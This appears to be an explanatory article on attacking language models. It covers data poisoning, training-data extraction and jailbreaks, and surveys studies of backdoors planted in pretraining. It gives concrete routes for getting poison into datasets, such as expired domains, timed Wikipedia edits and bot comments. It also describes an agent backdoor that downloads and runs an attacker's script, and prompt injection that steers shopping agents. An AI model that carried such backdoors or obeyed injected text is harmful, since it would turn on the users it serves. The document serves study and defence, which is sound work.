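# Data poisoning, training-data extraction and jailbreaks: three ways to attack a language model, and how to test for all of them

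## How a language model is built, and where an attacker can reach it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such a model, which is trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, and usually has filters around it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. An attacker can tamper with the text the model learns from (data poisoning), recover some of that text from the finished model (training-data extraction), or write a prompt that gets the model to do what its developer trained it not to do (a jailbreak). Which of these an attacker can attempt depends on which stages of the model's development and use they can reach.

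Commercial developers publish little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published nearly all of the process for Olmo 3, a family of models it released in late 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for every stage, so we can follow one model, the version with 7 billion weights that reasons before it answers, from the raw web to the finished assistant. It is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and their recipes surely differ in detail, but the order of the stages is standard.

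### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training shifts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The penalty for a bad guess is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave it a probability of 1/4, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39; if it gave 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. Over a text of N tokens:

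loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers who attack models use an unusually low loss on a passage as a hint that the model was trained on it, and high perplexity as a sign of gibberish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to make models produce nonsense in response to a trigger, and treated a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a sign of visibly degraded text.

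Most of the text comes from the web. Olmo's came largely from Common Crawl, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a non-profit snapshot of billions of pages. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They used simple rules to remove the 84.6% that came from sites on a blocklist for spam and adult content, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. Removing duplicates then cut the collection from about 39 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Deduplication saves computing time and limits memorization, which is the encoding of specific training text in the weights in a way that lets someone later recover information about it. The team also removed academic PDFs that contained sensitive personal information, 4.9% of those left at that point.

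The team then put some repetition back on purpose. A classifier scored each page for quality, and the best pages could appear up to seven times. The final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code on GitHub. A shorter training run followed on 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen data, much of it text that other models had written.

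So anyone who can publish a web page, a PDF or a code repository can get text into the model's training data. This access is weak, because an outsider controls only a tiny fraction of the data and does not know whether or when a crawler will collect their text (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026, *Can Open Be Too Open?*). But the rules above look for spam and clutter, so a tidy page with a false claim on it passes them. If the quality classifier scores the page highly, it may even be included several times.

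### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more similar questions. Post-training turns the model into an assistant in several steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers, using much the same next-token loss as before. Olmo's set had about 2.27 million examples. About 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, and about 90,000 (4% of the set) came from three collections of safety prompts. Developers do refusal training in this step and the next, showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. Refusal is therefore a learned behavior, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

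The people with access at this point are those who write, collect or label the examples. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an attacker might become one, though nobody has studied closely how practical that is. Other models also supply examples. DeepSeek R1, a model by a Chinese company, wrote the answers to Olmo's chat and safety prompts, so its tendencies could pass into Olmo. Users provide a slower route, as the WildChat prompts show. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that hostile feedback from users of a deployed system can enter the training data of the next one.

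In preference training, the next stage, the model learns which of two answers is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The raters are a different group from the people who write fine-tuning examples, and they can do damage by preferring the wrong answers, without writing any harmful text. Batzolis and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning and preference training as separate targets.

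In this step, Olmo's developers trained it directly on 200,000 pairs of answers, without using human raters. A strong model wrote the preferred answer in each pair, and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one.

The last step was reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts, mostly with rewards that a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the model's result with a known one. For code, it runs tests. For open-ended chat, another language model acts as the judge and gives a score between 0 and 1. No human rates the answers during this step, but someone supplies the reference answers, the tests and the judge, and an attacker who could alter any of them would alter what the model learns.

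Many developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them without showing the customer the weights. Anyone with an account can therefore directly control an entire training set, though a small one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a separate kind of access. Souly and colleagues used a public fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

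### Deployment, and open weights

A production model is one that the public uses through an app or a programming interface (API), with safeguards in place. These safeguards are the model's refusal training and the filters around it, which check users' inputs and the model's outputs. An ordinary user can only send prompts, but can try as many as the provider tolerates. Batzolis and colleagues observe that such a user has valid credentials and works through the intended interface, so the defences that keep outsiders away do not apply.

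Third parties can also reach the model here, because an assistant that browses the web or reads e-mail takes in text written by people who have no account with the provider.

Some developers, including Olmo's, release their models' weights for anyone to download. An attacker who has the weights can run the model with no filters, train the refusals away at little cost, and use the weights to search for inputs that defeat the model. Zingg and colleagues add that attacks found this way sometimes work on other models, and that a developer cannot recall a release. An attacker can also poison a copy of the weights and pass it off as the original on a lookalike website. But Zingg and colleagues report that open weights help only marginally in finding out what was in the training data.

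Employees of the developer can reach almost everything, subject to code review, audits and access controls.

### The attacks by name

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a company might fill forums with praise for its product, hoping that future chatbots will recommend it.

A backdoor is attacker-chosen behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, the model wrote normally until a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and then produced gibberish. Li and colleagues list other triggers from the literature, including topics, languages and long text templates. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because testers have no reason to include the trigger.

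Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training data. For example, a novelist might measure the model's loss on a chapter of her book to see whether it is low enough to suggest that the model was trained on it. Extraction goes further and gets the model to output memorized text word for word, or nearly so. For instance, someone might type the first line of a stranger's e-mail signature and have the model complete it with the stranger's real telephone number.

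A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that makes a model do what its training or filters should prevent. In a common example, a user asks for weapon-making instructions as part of a story and gets a usable answer. In prompt injection, the instructions (or a backdoor's trigger) are in other material the model reads rather than in what the user types. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides text on a product page so that automated shopping agents buy the more expensive item.

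*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) criticizes the use of "poisoning" to refer variously to training data, a store of documents that the model searches while it answers, or its saved memory of earlier chats. Text planted in a searchable store doesn't change the model's weights, so it belongs with prompt injection, even if people call it poisoning.

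Poisoning changes a model through its training data, and extraction recovers training data from the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce a forbidden answer without changing its weights or training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes both jailbreaks and poisoning as attacks that run from data to model, which makes sense if a prompt counts as data. But this grouping obscures a practical difference, because an attacker has to enter a jailbreak again in each new conversation, while a backdoor planted by poisoning is present in every copy of the model.

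### Attack success rates

The usual score for an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. For a backdoor, that is how often a prompt containing the trigger sets off the planted behaviour. For a jailbreak, it is less clear what to count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published jailbreak rates usually give the share of harmful requests that the attacker got answered, and that papers allow different numbers of attempts per request.

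The number of attempts matters a great deal, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success within k attempts is therefore

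1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 392 attempts, it is 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure counted the best of 392 responses per request, while the second counted a single response. They then tested a smaller version of Llama 2 on a different set of requests, sending each harmful request 50 times with no jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In another study, which judged success slightly differently, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model.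 Much of the success credited to the design of these methods may have come from repeated attempts.

Because p differs from one request to the next, putting its average into the formula gives only an upper limit on how many requests will succeed, and the true number can be far lower. If 100 requests each have p = 1%, about 63 will have succeeded after 100 attempts each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average p is still 1%, but only one will have succeeded. Real attempts are also not always independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider closes after ten tries will do worse.

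Somebody, or more often some program, also has to decide whether each response was a success, and this judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it errs in different directions, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The problem gets worse with many attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, at random, the measured success rate within 100 attempts will be about 63%, even for a model that refused every time.

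## How poisoned text gets into a training set

An attacker can publish a web page but can't make a developer train on it. For years, poisoning researchers skipped this problem by assuming that the attacker had already altered the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could be sure of getting material into a popular dataset.

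### Buying expired domains

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from the original sites. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and then anybody can buy them. The buyer can put a new image at the old address, and the dataset will still pair it with the old caption.

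Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. An attacker who first bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

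The team bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied, returned only error messages, and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total). The attack made the model misclassify the targeted picture 60% of the time.

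Publishers can prevent this by listing a cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) of each file, so that downloaders can discard any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now do so. But harmless changes also alter the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

This attack mostly applies to image datasets. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, so someone who buys a domain can't change an existing release, though they could publish new text for the next one.

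### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Developers train models on snapshots, complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, so a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

An attacker therefore needs to know when the software will copy a given article. For English Wikipedia, the job takes nearly a day. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the starting time, so the last snapshot gives a good estimate for the next one:

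expected copying time = start of new snapshot + (article's copying time in last snapshot − start of last snapshot)

This estimate was usually right to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edits too early risks an editor undoing the change, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who best balanced these risks could get edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They calculated this from public records and made no edits. They also ignored account bans and limits on editing speed, which would make such a large attack unlikely. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%.

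Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the documents. But English Wikipedia has around seven million articles, so 6.5% is still roughly 450,000 articles. The absolute number may matter more than the share. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the AI Security Institute, summarizes a study by Souly and colleagues in which as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

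### Commenting on ordinary web pages

On the rest of the web, an attacker can't predict which pages will end up in a dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who deals with this by using bots to post comments on a very large number of pages.

To avoid harming real sites, they worked on archived pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through the public software used to prepare Dolma 3.

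| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All of the above | 0.13% |

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. Those 190,000 pages include ones with no comments, which a bot could skip. On pages that do have comments, about 4% of planted comments survive, so an attacker would need roughly 6,300 comments, which is well within reach of an ordinary spam operation.

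The real number would probably be higher. The simulation starts with the comment already on the page, so moderators and spam filters never have a chance to remove it. The researchers posted live comments only on test sites they ran themselves. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter let people post without an account.

Advertising also puts text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots and found no advertiser's text in the archived pages. The text was missing because advertisements load only after a browser runs the page's scripts.

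To test whether comments like these would affect a model, they also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that included claims such as Boeing being better than Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When the claims made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model favoured the promoted company 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rates were 53.6% and 51.3%, so a campaign to promote a brand this way might have very little effect on a finished assistant.

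### Poisoning as protest

Some people already openly plant bad text on the web. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online movement that hopes to feed future models enough false or corrupted material to make them less useful.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of three of the movement's tools. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. Participating website owners set their servers to forward requests from AI crawlers to it. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

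Poison Fountain does more or less what its developer promises. The researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one real defect in 68% of them, such as a programming function that doesn't exist or a news report about a made-up baseball team. But the movement behind it seems small. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, and only 151 were about data poisoning. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half the posts in the forum devoted to it.

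Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents of these tools' output, all from three sites run by the tools' own developers. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. Commercial AI developers also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so the total could be much larger.

Nobody knows whether this material makes models worse, since Zhang and colleagues didn't train any on it. It may not, because Poison Fountain's pages are each wrong in a different way, and a model may not learn anything consistent from them. In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, all 250 documents taught the model the same thing.

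### Do filtering and deduplication stop it?

Developers discard most of the text they crawl, including most of the poison. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, the filters removed about 94.5% of the planted comments that reached them, compared with about 93% of pages with their original comments. The rates are similar because the filters assess each page as a whole, by features such as its language and length, and a short comment rarely changes the result. An attacker can make up for these losses by posting more comments.

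Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through four public sets of filters, alongside raw web pages and raw code from GitHub.

| Filters | Poison Fountain output kept | Raw material kept |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |

The text results overstate how well the poison survives filtering, because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. The code result matters only if someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's data comes from. Still, the filters removed text for its format, not for being wrong, and genuine technical documentation often failed the same rule. The very strict DCLM filters kept almost no poison, but they also rejected 98.8% of documents from FineWeb, which other filters had already cleaned.

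Deduplication helps even less. Adding a short comment to two different pages doesn't make them duplicates, and deduplication had no effect in the comment simulation. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so all 14 of its archived documents were different. Deduplication did work against the blogger's tarpit, which served the same few pages at many addresses.

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, which is a more serious obstacle to poisoning. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but false claims in plain English survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing would therefore spoil many backdoors that depend on an odd string. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that filters have little to detect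 in poison written as ordinary prose, but they added their documents to a dataset after filtering and so didn't test this.

The public filters that researchers can test therefore catch crude poison, but they don't catch every kind. Commercial developers may have better filters.

### Routes that avoid the web

An attacker inside the supply chain doesn't have to get past a crawler. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples chooses both the prompt and the answer, and the examples go into a dataset much smaller than a web crawl. Hu and colleagues point out that these attacks need access that ordinary web users lack. The contractor is also easier to trace than an anonymous commenter, because the developer knows who supplied the work.

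Far more people can tamper with user feedback, but each of them has less control over what enters the training set. The developer decides which conversations to keep and may use only part of each one. With Olmo, for example, a hostile user could have influenced only the questions, because another model wrote the answers. If a developer trains on users' ratings, an attacker with many accounts could try to reward bad answers with high ratings.

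Shared datasets spread poison because developers build new collections out of old ones. Carlini and colleagues found that two smaller image datasets consisted almost entirely of images from a single larger one, so anything planted in the larger one could end up in all three. Hashes show only that a file hasn't changed since its publisher listed it, so they don't protect against a dishonest publisher or someone who has broken into the publisher's systems.

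An attacker can train a poisoned model and publish its weights for others to download. They control all of the training data and don't have to get poisoned text past anyone's filter. But they have to persuade people to use their version, and the original developer's model is unaffected.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain trick. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found only one domain that fitted the pattern, but its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They also sampled a few thousand domains in LAION-400M whose images had changed and found nothing malicious.

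Protest text has got further, into a public dataset that developers use for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues searched part of that dataset, FineWeb, and found one page from Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents. The page was nonsense about the Red Sox and Las Vegas, and the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Any developer who trained on that part of FineWeb without further cleaning has trained on the page, though a single page of nonsense is unlikely to have had a noticeable effect.

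That is a confirmed case of planted text getting into real training data, but not of it changing a model's behavior. In all of the studies above, the researchers had themselves poisoned the models that behaved differently. A case in a commercial chatbot would be hard for outsiders to prove, since they would have to trace a wrong answer to particular documents in a dataset they can't see.

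## Backdoors planted during pretraining

Researchers can't learn what planted text would do to a model just by finding it in a public dataset, so they have added poison to datasets of their own and trained models on them from scratch. Training even one model this way is expensive, so the largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

### How a model learns a hidden rule

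Ordinary pretraining can plant a backdoor, because the model learns to predict each token from the text before it, and a trigger is part of that text. Suppose that a few hundred documents contain an odd string that is always followed by gibberish, and that no other document contains the string. Training on each of these documents shifts the weights so that gibberish becomes more probable after the string, and no other document trains the model to continue it differently. The rest of the data still trains the model to write normal prose after normal text. The lowest loss over the whole dataset therefore comes from producing gibberish after the string and normal prose everywhere else.

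The gibberish is different in every document, so the model can't memorize it, but it can learn that any token may come next. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a model that predicts sensible prose gives each random token a probability of one in ten million. Its loss is then about 16.1 per token. If it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, the loss falls to ln 100,000, or about 11.5, which is the lowest average loss possible on random text. A model that makes this prediction will write random text when it continues the string.

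The clean data keeps the rule conditional. *SilentCall* (2026) shows this with 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using different mixtures of poisoned and harmless examples. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the harmless ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

### Four goals and a large dose of poison

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), reports the first test of whether poison in pretraining data still affects a model after post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights, built like an early version of Olmo, on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. They planted one of four behaviours in each poisoned model.

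| Goal | Planted behaviour | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish after the trigger | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, including any private instructions, after the trigger | Above 1 billion weights, leaks more than clean models do under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | Favours one product or one false fact, with no trigger | Consistent bias towards the planted answers |
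| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests after the trigger | No measurable loss of safety |

The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker wouldn't know which chat format the developer would use, so the documents used the formats of five other models. Three of the four behaviours still carried over to Olmo's own format. They also persisted through supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

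Unlike the other attacks, belief manipulation affects every user who asks about the subject. The team tested it with new questions about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether California is larger than Texas. They poisoned a share of the data a hundred times larger than Graf and colleagues did in their test of brand promotion, where little of the effect remained after fine-tuning.

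The failed jailbreak is harder to interpret. The trigger changed the models' replies, which often broke down into incoherent text, but an automatic safety classifier detected no consistent increase in harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the pattern, because the models were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full Olmo run. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors could survive safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model.

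The team then retrained the gibberish models with less poison. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. Poisoning 0.0001% had no clear effect.

Poisoning even 0.1% of Olmo 3's main training mix would take 5.93 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the early Olmo data and an attacker might be able to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. That argument is weaker for Olmo 3, because only a tiny share of its documents come from Wikipedia. If a backdoor needed a fixed percentage of the data, larger datasets would be safer.

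### A number of documents, not a percentage

Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant while the datasets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they did three runs with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, making 72 models in all.

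The backdoor was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, and the team scattered these documents at random through the training data. They then had each model continue 300 pieces of text that it hadn't trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. This measures how garbled the output became, so the results aren't directly comparable with the percentage of gibberish answers in the earlier study.

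The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it didn't work with 100. The team tried nothing between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere in that range.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

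| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents to match the smallest. It would have needed about 5,400 if the percentage of poisoned documents had been what mattered. The backdoors also appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, for example, each model had seen half of its poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had seen.

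Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the poison being a smaller share of their training data. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-weight model gave similar results when trained on half, the standard amount and double the standard amount of data. The trigger's rarity probably matters too, because extra clean text doesn't contain the trigger and so doesn't directly teach the model to respond to it differently.

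### Varying the mixture

Full training runs for every question would have cost too much, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests by resuming training partway through with poison added. They used the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies of the weights from many points during training. These tests used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

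They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many went into a batch (the group of examples behind each update of the weights) and how often a poisoned batch appeared. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, even when one had seen far more clean text. The main exception was that each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into one batch. They guess that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so a hundred poisoned examples in one batch have less effect than the same hundred spread over many batches. Poisoned documents scattered around the web would usually end up in many different batches anyway.

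When the poison arrived also made little difference. The team took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from the halfway point and from almost the end, and gave each one batches made up entirely of poison. With the speed of learning held equal, all three had a high success rate after four batches. A formula that the team fitted to these results has no term for the amount of clean data:

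attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison. If it counts fully poisoned batches, the reading that fits the results, the formula gives a success rate of about 14% after one batch and 90% after four. The team warns that other formulas could fit about as well, so this one summarizes a few runs and shouldn't be used to predict results in larger models.

In the Pythia tests, clean data also made the backdoor more specific to its trigger. After a short period of training on only poisoned data, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger. These mistakes mostly disappeared after a little more clean training. That helps the attacker, because a tester who tries similar strings is less likely to find the backdoor. The model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point.

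### What clean training removes

More training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but slowly. In one test, the team added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training schedule, then finished the schedule with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and it still worked some of the time at the end. In other runs, the rate of decay depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, even though all of the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at first. The team compared only three mixtures and didn't claim to know why the rates differed.

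Training against the behaviour itself worked much better. The team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. They meant this to imitate safety training, but every example taught the model not to do the one thing the backdoor made it do. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples this well, unless safety training already covers the planted behaviour.

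Souly and colleagues say they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The gibberish backdoor in the earlier study survived it, but the lowest dose at which it clearly did was about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice the 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

### An agent that runs an attacker's command

A backdoor that makes a chatbot write gibberish has limited use to an attacker. Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous one in agents, which are language models that act by writing commands for a computer to run. When the trigger appeared, their agent wrote a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it on the user's machine. The attacker could replace the script at any time, and so use the same backdoor for a new attack months later.

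They trained models from scratch with the Qwen3 design at 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1%. Post-training used no poisoned data and had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line work, and about 15,000 safety examples. DPO then used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last stage, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at the same task and training favours the better ones.

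The team compared two kinds of trigger, rare strings and ordinary text. A rare string doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a support ticket or a web page. An ordinary trigger already occurs on the victim's machine. The team used any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, so a user at that company could set off the backdoor just by asking for help with a file.

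They also wrote two kinds of poisoned document. Some demonstrated the behaviour in made-up chats, as in the earlier experiments, with the trigger in the user's message and the command in the assistant's reply. Others stated the rule in technical prose, such as a note about a software update mentioning that this kind of path called for this command.

For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 new requests and ran the agent 32 times on each. A request counted as a success if the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once. These are the average rates after all post-training:

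| Trigger and type of poison | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path, rule stated | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary path, rule demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, rule stated | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, rule demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, which varied a lot. With the ordinary path and a stated rule, the three models with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

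The results also depend on allowing 32 attempts per request. On a single attempt, the largest model wrote the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If every request had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% would have succeeded within 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the rare string must have worked repeatedly on some requests and hardly ever on the rest.

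The backdoor was very hard to notice without the trigger. Poisoned models never wrote the command in a standard set of command-line tasks after post-training. When the team removed the rare string from its test requests, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never wrote it. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability and command-line skill.

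The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the requests that contained them. Requests with the ordinary path asked for help setting up software, which could plausibly involve downloading and running a script. Those with the rare string asked for unrelated jobs such as checking files, and the team had deliberately left out requests to install or download anything. Hu and colleagues report no test of the same setup requests with the company's name removed, so some of the 92.7% could be a response to setup requests in general. The agent responded just as often to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so it hadn't simply memorized a list of paths.

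Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. The team suggests that demonstrations teach a way of replying in chats, which clean chats can then overwrite, while a stated rule is more like a fact about the world, which nothing in post-training corrects. They didn't test this directly. The failed jailbreak in the earlier study used only demonstrations, so it might have worked better as prose.

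Post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the rare string and a stated rule, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, because the model had learned the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands. DPO and GRPO then changed the rate only slightly. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining could therefore have missed the backdoor.

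### The claim about 250 documents

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can make a model of up to 13 billion weights write gibberish after a trigger, when the model is tested before post-training. People often cite their work as showing that 250 documents can corrupt any language model, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. Graf and colleagues also took 250 as the attacker's target when they estimated how many web pages a spammer would need.

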